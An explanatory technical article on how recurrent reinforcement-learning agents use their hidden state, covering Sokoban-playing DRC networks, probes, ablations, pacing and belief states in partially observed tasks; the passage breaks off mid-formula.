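# Misreading recurrent agents: hidden state taken for belief, the current frame taken for the cause, decodable traces taken for memory

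## What a recurrent agent carries from one step to the next

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, usually an image (a frame), and takes an action, and the environment responds with the next observation. Many such agents contain a recurrent neural network, which carries activations forward from one update to the next. The hidden state is all the activations it carries forward. In an LSTM, a widely used recurrent design, the hidden state includes the cell state, a second store that the network updates through gates.

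In many recurrent agents, the hidden state stores information the agent saw earlier that the current frame no longer shows. It can also hold the unfinished results of a computation, even one about a scene that stays in plain view. People explaining an agent's behavior usually assume that the hidden state's job is to store the past, and overlooking its role in computation leads to three errors. They may mistake the hidden state for a probability distribution over unseen facts, attribute an action to whatever is salient in the current frame, or conclude that the agent remembers something because a classifier can read it out of the state.

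### Policies, updates and ticks

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions. In its most general form it takes the whole history, every frame and action so far, and returns a probability for each possible action. A memoryless policy uses only the latest observation. A recurrent agent falls between the two, because the history grows without limit while the hidden state has a fixed size. Its update is

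h_t = f(h_(t−1), x_t)

where x_t is the frame at time step t, h_t is the hidden state after that step, and f is the network, with the same weights every time. The agent then chooses its action on the basis of h_t. (Some designs also feed in the previous action.)

After three steps, the hidden state is h_3 = f(f(f(h_0, x_1), x_2), x_3). Frame 1 can therefore influence the action at step 3, which is the familiar reason for using recurrence. Recurrence also lets the network compute over several steps. Even if all three frames are the same, the network has applied f three times by step 3, and each application can build on the previous result.

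Some designs apply f more than once per time step. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced one such agent, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), and trained it on tasks including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Before each action, its network updates its state N times, receiving the same encoded frame each time. Each update is called a tick. With N = 3, the network has run 3 ticks before its first action and 30 before its tenth, and unless something resets the hidden state, tick 4 continues from where tick 3 stopped. In *HRM-Agent*, Dang and Rawlinson (2025) describe the same arrangement as two dimensions of time. Environment time counts the steps of an episode, and recurrent time runs inside a single step.

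### What the frame shows

Whether an agent needs to store anything depends first on how much its frames show. In a fully observed task, the current frame shows everything relevant to what happens next. The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent sees the state itself. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In a partially observed task, modeled as a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the frame leaves out some of the relevant information. A POMDP adds a set of observations and a function that generates an observation from the state, so two different states can produce the same frame.

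A fully observed game and a partially observed one can have the same rules and differ only in what their frames show. In *POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) built seven small video games in two versions each, with identical dynamics and controls, so that only the content of the frame varies. On the easy setting of a game called Navigator, agents with one type of recurrent network had an average return of 0.91 in the fully observed version and 0.44 in the partially observed one, where 1 is the upper bound. On the easy setting of CartPole, a pole-balancing game, agents with the same type of network averaged 0.99 in both. A fully observed game can still be unpredictable. For example, a maze whose doors open and close at random is fully observed if each frame shows the current position of every wall and door, and if those positions determine the probabilities of what comes next.

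In a fully observed task the past is, in one exact sense, worthless. RL Theory's *The Fundamental Theorem*, a set of lecture notes, gives the result for finite MDPs: some memoryless policy does at least as well as every policy that uses the history. The core of the proof is short. Take any policy, however elaborate its use of the past, and a distribution over starting states. For each state s and action a, add up the discounted probabilities that the agent is in s and takes a:

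ν(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t · P(S_t = s, A_t = a)

The policy's expected total reward is the sum of ν(s, a) · r(s, a) over all states and actions, so it depends on the policy only through ν. Define a memoryless policy that takes action a in state s with probability ν(s, a) / Σ_b ν(s, b). This policy has the same ν, so it earns the same expected reward without using the history. The proof then shows that a single memoryless policy is best from every starting state. Jamieson, in lecture slides for a University of Washington course, calls the result surprising because that policy does at least as well as every other policy, including randomised and history-dependent ones.

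The argument fails when the policy receives a frame instead of the state. Two histories can then end in the same frame but require different actions, and no function of the frame alone can return both.

### Why recurrence can help when nothing is hidden

A recurrent agent may still have a use for its hidden state in a fully observed task. The theorem guarantees that some function from states to actions is optimal, but it doesn't limit how much computation that function takes. A real network has a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of ticks before it must act, so it may not be able to compute the function within a single step.

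An invented agent, A, stands at a fork in a maze, and every frame shows the whole maze from above. The goal is 8 squares to the left, and the right-hand branch is a dead end. A's network finds the route by marking squares outward from the goal. It runs three ticks per time step, and the marking spreads by one square on each tick. Each new mark records the direction the marking came from, and marked squares stay marked. If A's own square is still unmarked after the third tick, A waits. Otherwise it moves in the direction recorded there.

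The marking extends 3 squares from the goal after the first time step and 6 after the second. On the second tick of the third step it reaches distance 8, where A is standing. So A waits on the first two frames and moves left on the third, although all three frames are identical. It then walks to the goal without a pause.

The task doesn't require memory, and the optimal memoryless policy goes left at once. Suppose the goal is worth 1 and γ is 0.95, the value Dang and Rawlinson use. An 8-step route is then worth about 0.95^8, or 0.66, and A's 10 steps are worth about 0.60, so the two waits reduce the value by roughly a tenth. With three ticks per step, however, A needs the hidden state it carries between steps. If someone cleared that state before every step, the marking would never get beyond distance 3, and A would wait at the fork forever and earn nothing. With eight ticks per step, A would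 go left on the first frame and need no carried state.

A is a simplified example, but in real networks, too, solving mazes depends on the amount of computation. *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021) describes networks that receive a single picture of a maze and must label every pixel as on or off the shortest path. The networks take no actions, so they are not agents, but each maze is in full view. Depth in a recurrent network counts every repetition of its layers. At a given depth, accuracy fell as the mazes grew. This is partly because a shallow network cannot combine information from distant parts of the picture. But eight of the networks' convolutions are enough to span the small mazes and twelve the large ones, and accuracy kept rising beyond a depth of 20. In a variant with a wider field of view, recurrent networks solved 75% of small mazes at depth 8 and 95% at depth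 20.

Extra ticks can help even after training has ended. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), recurrent networks trained on small mazes with 20 iterations solved about half of a set of larger ones. Five more iterations at test time brought the figure above 70% for some models. The weights and the picture stayed the same, so the gain can't have come from new information. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, took this much further and solved mazes of 201 × 201 squares with networks trained only on 9 × 9 mazes.

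An agent can spread such iterations over several time steps. Guez and colleagues point out that a deep feedforward network could in principle run an iterative procedure within a single step, but could not keep the partial result for the next. Two studies of a recurrent Sokoban agent report details similar to A's. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2025) found plans in its hidden state that grow backwards from the goal as well as forwards from the boxes. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024) observed that the agent "paces" in cycles at the start of a level, which gives its network extra computation, much as waiting does for A.

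Dang and Rawlinson looked for this kind of reuse directly, in fully observed mazes with doors. In one of their two environments, each episode has ten randomly placed walls and five doors, and each door can open or close with probability 0.05 at every step. They trained five models that start each time step from the final hidden state of the previous step, and five that start each step from a random vector. Both kinds learned to reach the goal in about 99% of episodes. The models evidently could do without the carried state, presumably because the mazes are small and the network runs enough updates per step to plan afresh. Still, carrying the state appeared to reduce the work of planning. The models that carried it learned faster in four of the five training runs, and their hidden state began each time step closer to the value it settled on, especially when no door had just changed.

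We would expect this if the network reuses a plan, but also from any network that starts from its last answer when successive answers are similar. The distances alone therefore don't establish that the state contains a path. They do count against the idea that the network was storing something the frame no longer showed, because in these mazes the frame shows everything.

### Stored facts, carried-over computation and unused traces

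A second invented agent, B, uses its hidden state for the ordinary purpose of carrying information from an earlier frame to a later step. As B walks down a corridor, frame 1 shows a lamp that is red or green with equal probability. Frames 2 and 3 don't show the lamp. At step 3 B reaches a junction, where it must turn left if the lamp was red and right if it was green. Frame 3 looks the same in both cases. B's network stores the colour in its hidden state at step 1, keeps it there through step 2 and uses it at step 3 to choose the turn.

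The lamp's colour in B is a stored fact, meaning information from an earlier frame that the agent uses but the current frame no longer shows. A's marks are a carried-over computation, a partial result that later ticks continue. One way to tell them apart is to ask what the hidden state adds for somebody who already has frame 3 and unlimited time to study it. B's hidden state adds one bit, the colour of the lamp, which the frame doesn't contain. A's hidden state saves work but adds no information about the maze, because anyone could work out the marks from frame 3 and then finish the job.

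The hidden state may also hold an unused trace, which is information about the past that has no effect on what the agent does. Suppose the lamp's colour stays in B's hidden state after the turn, in a stretch of corridor where no further action depends on it. The colour is then an unused trace. The same activations were a stored fact a moment earlier, so the label depends on the content's role at a given time.

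The nearest precedent for this division is in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021), which splits an agent's state into three parts. The epistemic state represents what the agent knows about its environment, and the situational state summarises its current situation. The algorithmic state is data that the agent keeps for later computation and that is "not intended to represent information about the environment or past observations". In one of the paper's examples, an agent maintains several rival estimates of how good each action is, draws one at random, and follows it for a fixed number of steps. The agent has to record which estimate it drew, and that record is not information about the environment. The scheme suits agents whose designer decides what each part of the state stores. Training does not assign these roles to separate parts of a hidden state, and a single activation can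 serve two purposes. An agent in a maze with hidden rooms would probably need to keep both the layout and a partly completed route.

Much writing on recurrent agents leaves out carried-over computation. Wang and colleagues describe the recurrent state as a summary of the trajectory, meaning the frames and actions so far. Lambrechts (2025), in *Learning to Remember the Past by Learning to Predict the Future*, calls it a statistic of the history and glosses this as "memory". According to *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven, 2026), the standard reading is that the hidden state tracks a belief, a probability distribution over the states the environment might be in. The paper proposes instead that the hidden state need only carry the part of the belief that determines the best action, namely how the achievable value changes as the state changes. In its experiments,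 though, most agents trained on reward alone had no such structure beyond what one could read linearly from the environment's state. The proposal is therefore better evidence that the belief reading is optional than a description of ordinary agents.

These descriptions are all mathematically correct, because the hidden state is always computed from the history, for A's marks as well as B's colour. The mistake comes in then inferring that the network kept this information because the current frame lacks it. That inference is often sound in partially observed tasks. Lambrechts (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, found that hidden states came to correlate with beliefs about the relevant facts as training went on. All three errors assume that the inference is always sound, in other words that recurrence only stores history.

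### Resetting the hidden state

One can test the assumption with an intervention, which means changing an input or an activation to see how the agent's behaviour changes. The simplest intervention resets the hidden state to its starting value just before step 3 and leaves the frames unchanged.

For A, the reset erases six squares of marking. The three ticks of step 3 extend the new marking only to distance 3, so A waits instead of going left, as it would have without the reset. Because A has not moved and the maze has not changed, the next frame is the same as the last. Two more such frames are enough to restore the six lost squares.

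| Time step | Marking extends to, no reset | Action | Marking extends to, reset before step 3 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | wait | 3 | wait |
| 2 | 6 | wait | 6 | wait |
| 3 | 9 | left | 3 | wait |
| 4 | 12 | left | 6 | wait |
| 5 | 15 | left | 9 | left |

A goes left at step 5 instead of step 3, and the two-step delay is the whole cost of the reset.

B cannot recover the lamp's colour, because after the reset its network has only frame 3 to work on, and frame 3 is the same for both colours. If B now turns left with probability p, it is correct with probability p when the lamp was red and 1 − p when it was green. With the two colours equally likely, its overall chance of being correct is ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½ for every value of p. Showing B frame 3 for more steps leaves this at ½, and B can do better only if it sees the lamp again.

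The two agents are hard to tell apart at step 3, because the reset makes both choose the wrong action. An experimenter who stopped there and wrote that each agent had "forgotten" something it needed would be right about B and wrong about A. The extra, unchanged frames separate the cases, but failure to recover is still weaker evidence than recovery, since an agent may fail merely because it can't restart its computation. A recovers because its network receives the maze again on every tick and can start marking from a blank state. Bansal and colleagues built the first of these properties, which they called recall, into their maze-solvers. When they swapped a network's internal features after 50 iterations, only the networks with recall recovered, although the task was the same for all of them and no fact had been hidden.

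Much research on recurrent agents relies on methods that don't change how the agent runs. One is the probe, a small, usually linear model trained to predict a chosen label from a network's activations. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) used probes on an agent's recurrent state to recover its position up to 50–100 steps into the past and the future, and took this as support for a capacity for memory and planning.

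A saliency map shows how strongly each part of an input affects the network's output. Wang and colleagues compute theirs from the gradient of the agent's estimated action values with respect to each pixel in the current frame or an earlier one.

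## A Sokoban agent that sees the whole board and still needs its hidden state

The closest real counterpart to the invented agent A is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so some mistakes are permanent. For example, a box pushed into a corner without a target will stay there, and the level is lost. Most of the experiments use boards of 10 × 10 squares, including a wall around the edge, with four boxes and four targets. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so computer scientists believe it has no efficient general solution.

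Each Sokoban frame shows the player and every wall, box and target, and moves are deterministic. The game is therefore fully observed, and some memoryless policy is optimal. If hidden state only stored the past, it would not help an agent here.

### How the DRC works

Guez and colleagues gave the DRC a hidden state laid out like the board. Its basic unit is the ConvLSTM, an LSTM whose activations form a grid. The DRC(3,3) has three layers and runs three ticks per time step. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one value for every square. To update a square, the network combines the values on that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. Information therefore moves one square each time a layer updates, except through a shortcut that summarises each channel over the whole board and passes the summary to the next tick.

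An encoder first turns the frame into a grid of features, i_t. If s_(t−1) is the hidden state at the end of the previous time step, the new hidden state is

s_t = f(f(f(s_(t−1), i_t), i_t), i_t)

The encoded frame enters all three layers at every tick, so the network, like the maze-solvers with recall, doesn't need to keep a copy of the puzzle. The top layer's output at one tick also feeds the bottom layer at the next, so the network runs nine layers of computation in sequence before each action. Any computation that needs more than nine layers has to continue at the next time step, and only the hidden state carries the partial result forward.

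Guez and colleagues trained the DRC by model-free reinforcement learning. They gave it rewards but no model of the game's rules and no planning procedure, so any planning had to come from training.

### Extra time on an unchanged frame

After training, Guez and colleagues tested whether the network could use extra time. At the start of each level, they replaced its actions with up to ten no-ops before letting it play. Each no-op is a thinking step, in which the agent receives a frame but its action leaves the board unchanged. Across five DRC networks tested on the same 5,000 medium-difficulty levels, success rose by about 5%. Ten thinking steps give a DRC(3,3) 30 more ticks but no new information about the level.

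A plain LSTM also carries its state forward, but it gained nothing from the extra steps. Recurrence lets a network continue a computation, but the network still has to learn a useful one in training. The LSTM also played much worse. With three layers and three ticks, it solved 74% of easy levels, while the DRC(3,3) solved 99%.

How the medium levels were selected limits what we can conclude from the 5% gain from thinking steps. Guez and colleagues trained a DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick, and reset its hidden state at every time step. It solved about 95% of easy levels. They then generated new levels and kept the ones it failed to solve in ten attempts. So even a small network can solve most ordinary Sokoban levels without carried state, and the gain comes from levels selected because such a network had failed them.

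Larger networks can do without carried state on many of the medium levels too. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) and a ResNet, a deep feedforward network that carries nothing from one time step to the next. After two billion steps of training, the DRC solved 77% of medium levels and the ResNet 59%. The game itself doesn't require a hidden state, but a DRC needs one because a network trained with carried state comes to depend on it.

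In the same study, six thinking steps raised the DRC's success on medium levels by 4.7%, but with more than 16 steps success fell slightly. Taufeeque and colleagues gave the same figure in 2025 for ten repeated frames. The levels that benefited tended to have longer solutions. On levels that the network solved only when given six thinking steps, it had otherwise pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. A greedy first push can permanently block the rest of a level, so the extra time seems to help mainly by letting the agent form a longer plan before it commits to a move. The effect varies by level. The network solved one level with 0 to 16 thinking steps but failed it with 32 or more, while another level needed 128.

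### Reading and changing the plan

Success rates don't show what the network computes in the extra time. To find out, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the hidden state of a DRC(3,3) in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. For every square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Besides the four directions, each probe could predict "never", for squares where this would not happen again. The labels describe what the agent does later, so the researchers could assign them only after it had finished the level.

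Each of these probes received only the 32 activations that one layer holds for the square in question. Bush's summary of the work, *Model-Free Planning*, reports the scores as macro F1, which combines false alarms and misses and averages the result over the five labels. A perfect score is 1. At every layer, the probes scored above 0.8 for the agent's movements and above 0.86 for the boxes. Probes that received the board itself scored about 0.2 and 0.25. A linear probe evidently can't work out the route from the board, so the network must have already computed it.

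Bush and colleagues then held the agent still for the first five time steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' scores rose over those ticks while the frame stayed the same. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues likewise found that the plan became longer and more accurate. Their probe for box movements was right more than 90% of the time even 50 steps ahead.

These scores measure how well the plan predicts what the agent goes on to do, though both groups treat them as a measure of the plan's quality. The scores would rise even if the network were only settling on a bad plan. That is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the agent's success rate is also higher after thinking steps. Bush and colleagues also compared versions of the agent saved during the first 50 million steps of training. The better the probes could read a version's plan, the more extra levels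 it solved when given five thinking steps.

The researchers edited the plan to test whether the agent acts on it. A linear probe has a weight vector for each label, and adding that vector to the activations for a square shifts them towards the label. The researchers designed 25 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 25 in which it could push the last box to its target by a short or a long route. They reflected and rotated these to produce 200 levels of each type. Without edits, the agent takes the short route. The edits marked squares on the short route "never" and added a direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, the researchers made the same edits with vectors of similar size from randomly initialised probes.

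| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random probes' results had standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so most of the margins are rough. The clearest case is the box's route at layer 3, where random vectors almost never worked. The levels were also simple, and the researchers repeated the "never" edits at every time step. The experiment shows that the agent follows the plan while repeated edits hold it in place, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of a single edit.

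Taufeeque and colleagues found that on ordinary hard levels, the network usually formed a better plan after they stopped editing, and followed that instead. The board is still in view, so the network can work out the route again, as agent A did after its reset.

### Pacing

Experimenters impose thinking steps, but the DRC also gains time by pacing in cycles, which Taufeeque and colleagues studied in detail in 2024. In each cycle, the agent returns to its starting state without touching a box. An optimal policy would never do this, because each step reduces the reward by 0.1. A memoryless policy that always gives the same action for the same frame could never leave the cycle once it had started. If the agent starts a loop from one square and later leaves that square for a box, it has seen the same frame both times. Unless the action was chosen by chance, the difference came from the agent's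 hidden state.

On the medium levels the researchers recorded 13,702 cycles, most of which started in the first five steps of a level. On hard levels, they compared each step in a cycle with a step at the same time in another episode, outside any cycle. The plan was worse when a cycle began, with an F1 score of 51% for the box probe against 68% outside cycles. During cycles the score rose by 0.96 points per step, against 0.60 outside them, and the plan grew by 2.03 squares per step, against 1.37. A poor plan has more room to improve, so the faster progress alone doesn't show that the agent paces in order to plan.

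The interventions are stronger evidence. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early cycles. In a second test, the researchers waited until the agent was about to begin a cycle of N steps and made it take N thinking steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the path it had originally taken after the cycle for at least 30 steps, the median length of a whole solution on easy levels. So for most cycles, the time taken matters much more than the walking.

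They also retrained the network with a no-op action that carried a smaller penalty than a move. As that penalty shrank, the agent stood still more often, but the total time it spent on no-ops and cycles stayed about the same. The share of levels solved fell from 70% to 60%. Taufeeque and colleagues call the pacing deliberate, which may go too far. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a cycle scored only 31%, against 13% for always answering yes, so the network probably has no clear representation of its own pacing. The evidence does support the narrower claim that training favoured walking about while the plan is still poor.

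### How the network builds a path

In 2025 Taufeeque and colleagues examined the same network's weights and found they could read the plan without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels and classed 59 as path channels. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high activation on a square means a box on that square will go right. Other path channels do the same for the agent's steps, or combine several directions. Short-term channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term channels cover moves from 10 to 50 steps ahead. With both kinds, the network can plan to push one box down through a square now and another to the right through the same square later.

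A path starts from the frame. The weights that connect the encoded frame to the path channels activate a few squares beside the boxes, the targets and the agent. Other weights, the plan extension kernels, then lengthen the path by copying activation from one square to the next in the channel's direction. Some extend it forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. The kernels for turns, which pass activation to the channel for another direction, are weaker, so a path tends to run straight until something stops it. At walls and targets, the network adds negative values that stop the path from extending.

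The same kernels spread negative values as well as positive ones, which is how the network prunes a path that leads nowhere. On one 20 × 20 level, a path growing backwards from the target continued straight ahead at a junction, met a wall, turned and met another wall. The negative activation at the second wall then spread back along the path to the junction and weakened the route straight ahead, until the other branch took over and eventually joined the path from the box. When the researchers forced the activation at those walls to be positive, the pruning stopped and the network planned a route through the wall. They repeated the test on cases from 512 levels, and the change stopped the neighbouring square of the path from losing activation 85% of the time in long-term channels and 49% of the time in short-term ones.

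If two short-term channels propose different directions for the same square, each suppresses the other and only the stronger one stays active. The researchers built a level with two equally good routes and removed the weights through which the two channels suppress each other, and both routes stayed active. After the agent moves, the next frame shows the agent or the box in its new place, which cancels the part of the plan just carried out. The rest of the plan stays in the hidden state for later ticks.

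This closely resembles agent A's marks, although the real network works from both ends and can retract what it has marked. The researchers trained four other DRC(3,3) networks from different random starting weights, and these developed the same kinds of channel and kernel. The account still can't explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why shifting an obstacle slightly sometimes changes the plan for no good reason.

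### Is it search?

Opinions differ on what to call this process, partly because the papers define planning differently. Guez and colleagues avoided the question by defining planning through behaviour, such as the ability to benefit from thinking time. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They concluded that the DRC does all three and that its method resembles "parallelized bidirectional search". Their evidence that it evaluates plans is a set of example episodes in which the decoded route is at first impossible and then changes.

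In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues defined search more strictly, as generating several plans, evaluating the predicted outcome of each and selecting the one with the highest value. They reported, with low confidence, that the DRC doesn't do this. Using probes, they found no separate values for rival plans. They also found little relation between the thinking time a level needed and the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine to solve it. They acknowledge that neither result rules out a search that uses other heuristics.

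The 2025 work found two of the missing pieces: rival routes can be active at the same time, and the network has a mechanism for choosing between them. But the choice doesn't depend on the reward each route would bring. In one experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly drawn routes in its hidden state, one 13 squares long in total and the other 7. Each was two squares short of the target. The network completed both and kept the longer one, although every extra step reduces the reward. When they left the longer route three squares short, the network kept the shorter one. The selection works like a race, and it usually favours short routes because a path grows only a few squares per tick and a short one tends to connect first.

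The same paper compares the activations to a value function and presents the network as an example of a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself optimises for a goal. The race only partly supports that description. The network searches in the loose sense that it generates candidate paths and eliminates some of them, but there is no good evidence that it compares them by predicted reward. Whether or not it does, the hidden state has the same function, because a path half drawn at the end of one time step is a partial result for the next to continue.

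### What removing the carried state can show

The most direct test of that function is an ablation, which removes part of a network to see what stops working. In 2025 Taufeeque and colleagues zeroed a channel's carried-over value and let the network recompute the channel from the frame and the other channels. This erases what the channel had built up over several time steps but still lets it take part in the current computation.

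Doing this to all 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, while doing it to the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, the researchers also chose 37 path channels at random, and the loss was 41.3%. The frame still showed the entire board, so the network had access to every fact about the level, but it lost work it had already done and could not redo in time.

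A cruder ablation did far more damage. The researchers left the cell state alone and replaced the LSTM's output, the other part of the hidden state, with its average value at the first tick of every time step. The network then solved no levels. The replacement probably disrupted the current computation as well as erasing the previous one, because the average is likely a pattern the network never produces in play. It is less likely that all of the network's play depends on carried results, since the ResNet carries nothing and solves 59% of medium levels. Taufeeque and colleagues chose the gentler ablation partly to stay closer to what the network encounters in training.

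Resets raise the same problem in a milder form. A network's starting state occurs many times in training, but only with the first frame of a level. In Sokoban the mismatch is probably small, because a half-finished board looks much like the opening of another level, except that some boxes are already on targets. In other tasks it could be large. An agent that fails after a reset may have lost a stored fact or a partial result, or it may just be in a situation that training never prepared it for.

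Thinking steps can also lead a network into unfamiliar states, because in normal play the frame changes with almost every move. A few repeats seem harmless. The DRC already receives each frame three times, and when the researchers replaced cycles with thinking steps, it mostly carried on as before. The decline beyond 16 steps suggests that long runs are riskier. So when more thinking brings no further gain, the network may still have more to compute. On zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15, for instance, the DRC failed however long it had to think. The later study traced failures on large levels to paths that fade as they lengthen. When the weights that maintain the hidden state were strengthened by a fifth, the network solved zigzag levels of up to 25 × 25.

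### Training with and without carried state

Training separate networks can avoid this problem, because no network then faces a change it never met in training. Dang and Rawlinson did this for mazes, and Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) did it for Sokoban in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*. They trained ConvLSTM agents with and without carried state, giving both kinds about the same amount of computation per time step. Within that budget, they varied how much of the computation ran in successive layers and how much in parallel. Each agent made only one pass through its layers per frame, so any further work on the same plan had to happen in later time steps.

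The agents with carried state were better at all three budgets. At the smallest budget, the best agent with carried state, which had four layers, outperformed the best agent without it, which had eight. The agents with carried state stopped gaining from extra layers between two and four layers, while at the largest budget the agents without it were still improving at 16. We would expect this if the hidden state carries computation, because time steps could then substitute for some of the layers.

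Anokhin and colleagues also used probes like Bush's to compare two large agents that carried their state. The four-layer agent had the more complete plan at first, but the two-layer agent caught up over the next few time steps, and the two performed almost equally well. Such comparisons avoid unfamiliar states, but they show what carried state allows networks to learn, whereas an ablation tests what one particular network uses it for.

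In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues probed the ResNet, a feedforward network, and could decode future box movements with an F1 score of 84.5%, about as well as in the DRC. The ResNet's plan improved from layer to layer within a time step but not from one time step to the next, because the network recomputes everything for each frame. Finding a plan in an agent's activations is therefore not enough to show that the agent carries computation from one time step to the next. The plan also has to develop across time steps, or the agent has to do worse when it loses the carried-over state.

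### Results beyond Sokoban

Sokoban suits the DRC unusually well because the rules are local and the hidden state has the same layout as the board. Evidence from other tasks is thinner. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC on Mini PacMan, where the agent collects food in a maze while ghosts chase it. The probes that worked in Sokoban decoded little there. A probe for the agent's approach to nearby squares over a limited horizon did better, provided it could also use activations from neighbouring squares. In *Model-Free Planning*, Bush takes this as a sign that the agent uses a different procedure, searching forwards to varying depths, but calls the results preliminary and is unsure how to interpret them.

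The same summary describes a DRC trained on mazes from 5 × 5 to 25 × 25 squares. Given enough ticks, its hidden state contained routes through much larger mazes, up to 199 × 199. The network couldn't follow these routes, because the part that chooses actions can't accept a larger board. These are individual examples, but they suggest that the procedure is general enough to continue for far more ticks than it needed in training.

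Anokhin and colleagues found the same shift towards fewer layers in language models they trained on about a billion tokens of web text. This is weaker evidence here than their Sokoban results, because a language model sees only a limited stretch of text at a time, so its hidden state may help by storing earlier text as well as by continuing a computation.

Other work changes how much an agent computes before it acts. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses networks that repeat some of their layers within a single decision, as the DRC does. *Looped Actor* (2026) lets the number of repetitions vary with the current state. A DRC runs three ticks whether the position is easy or hard, which is presumably why pacing helps it. An agent that can run more ticks on hard positions may finish its plan before it moves. It would then gain less from pacing and have less unfinished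 planning to carry over to the next step.

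## When a hidden state does track a belief about unseen facts

The player sees the whole board in Sokoban, so a belief about the board would always be certain. But in partially observed tasks, there are good theoretical reasons and a fair amount of evidence for reading the hidden state as a belief.

### How a belief changes with each observation

A belief state gives each possible state s of the environment its probability, given all observations and actions so far:

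b(s) = P(s | history)

When the agent takes action a and receives observation o′, Bayes' rule turns b into a new belief b′:

b′(s′) = η · O(o′ | s′) · Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

Here T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, O(o′ | s′) is the probability of observing o′ in state s′, and η scales the results so that they add up to 1. The sum updates the old belief to account for what the action or chance may have changed. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to the states in which the new observation was likely.

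The arithmetic is easy to follow in Tiger, a standard test problem. A tiger waits behind one of two doors and a treasure lies behind the other. Opening the tiger's door costs 100, opening the other earns 10, and for a cost of 1 the agent can listen for the tiger. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, use a version in which listening gives the correct side 80% of the time. The agent starts at 50%. If the first report is "left", the probability that the tiger is on the left becomes

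(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.80

and a second "left" raises it to

(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 0.94

The tiger stays where it is, so the sum in the update changes nothing. In a harder version, the tiger switches sides with probability 0.1 at each step. The 80% belief would then drop to 74% before the second report, which would raise it to about 92% instead of 94%.

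If the tiger doesn't move, each "left" multiplies the odds that it is on the left by 4, and each "right" divides them by 4. The reports "left, right, left" therefore produce the same belief as a single "left". A belief omits the order of the reports, and even their number, when these make no difference to what the agent should expect.

### Why the belief is enough

Let p be the probability that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right-hand door then has an expected payoff of 10p − 100(1 − p). This is −45 at the start, −12 after one report of "left" and about +3.5 after two. Whether the agent should open the door or get another report depends only on p, not on which reports produced it.

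The same holds in any POMDP. Given the current state and the agent's future actions, what happens next doesn't depend on the past. Two histories with the same belief therefore give the same probabilities for every future reward and observation, whatever the agent plans to do. If the same actions and observations follow both histories, their beliefs also stay equal. Lambrechts writes the result as Q(history, a) = Q(b, a), where b is the belief and Q is the best total discounted reward the agent can expect after taking action a.

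The belief update also has the same form as a recurrent network's hidden-state update, since it needs only the previous belief and the latest action and observation. A network could therefore act optimally by learning to update its hidden state the way the belief is updated. Agent B, which had to remember the colour of a lamp, is the limiting case. Its belief that the lamp was red goes from 50% to either 0% or 100% on the first frame and stays there.

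Computing a belief requires the transition function T and the observation function O, which a model-free agent doesn't have, so it may or may not end up with anything like a belief.

### Agents trained to predict the value of their actions

In 2022, Lambrechts looked for beliefs in agents trained by recurrent Q-learning, in which a recurrent network learns to predict Q-values from the history. The agents never received a belief. The experimenters knew how each environment worked, so they could compute the belief separately and compare it with the hidden state.

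In the T-Maze, the first observation shows which way to turn at the end of a corridor 50 or 100 squares long, so the task is a longer version of B's. In a stochastic variant, the agent moves in a random direction 30% of the time. In Mountain Hike, the agent has to climb to a summit with only a noisy reading of its altitude, and in the "varying" form it also isn't told which way it is facing.

The measure was mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the hidden state reduces uncertainty about the belief. It is hard to compute directly for a large network, so the experimenters trained a second network to estimate it. This network gives a score F to a pair made up of a hidden state and a belief. Some pairs come from the same history, and others combine a hidden state from one history with a belief from another. The quantity

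mean of F over matched pairs − log(mean of e^F over mismatched pairs)

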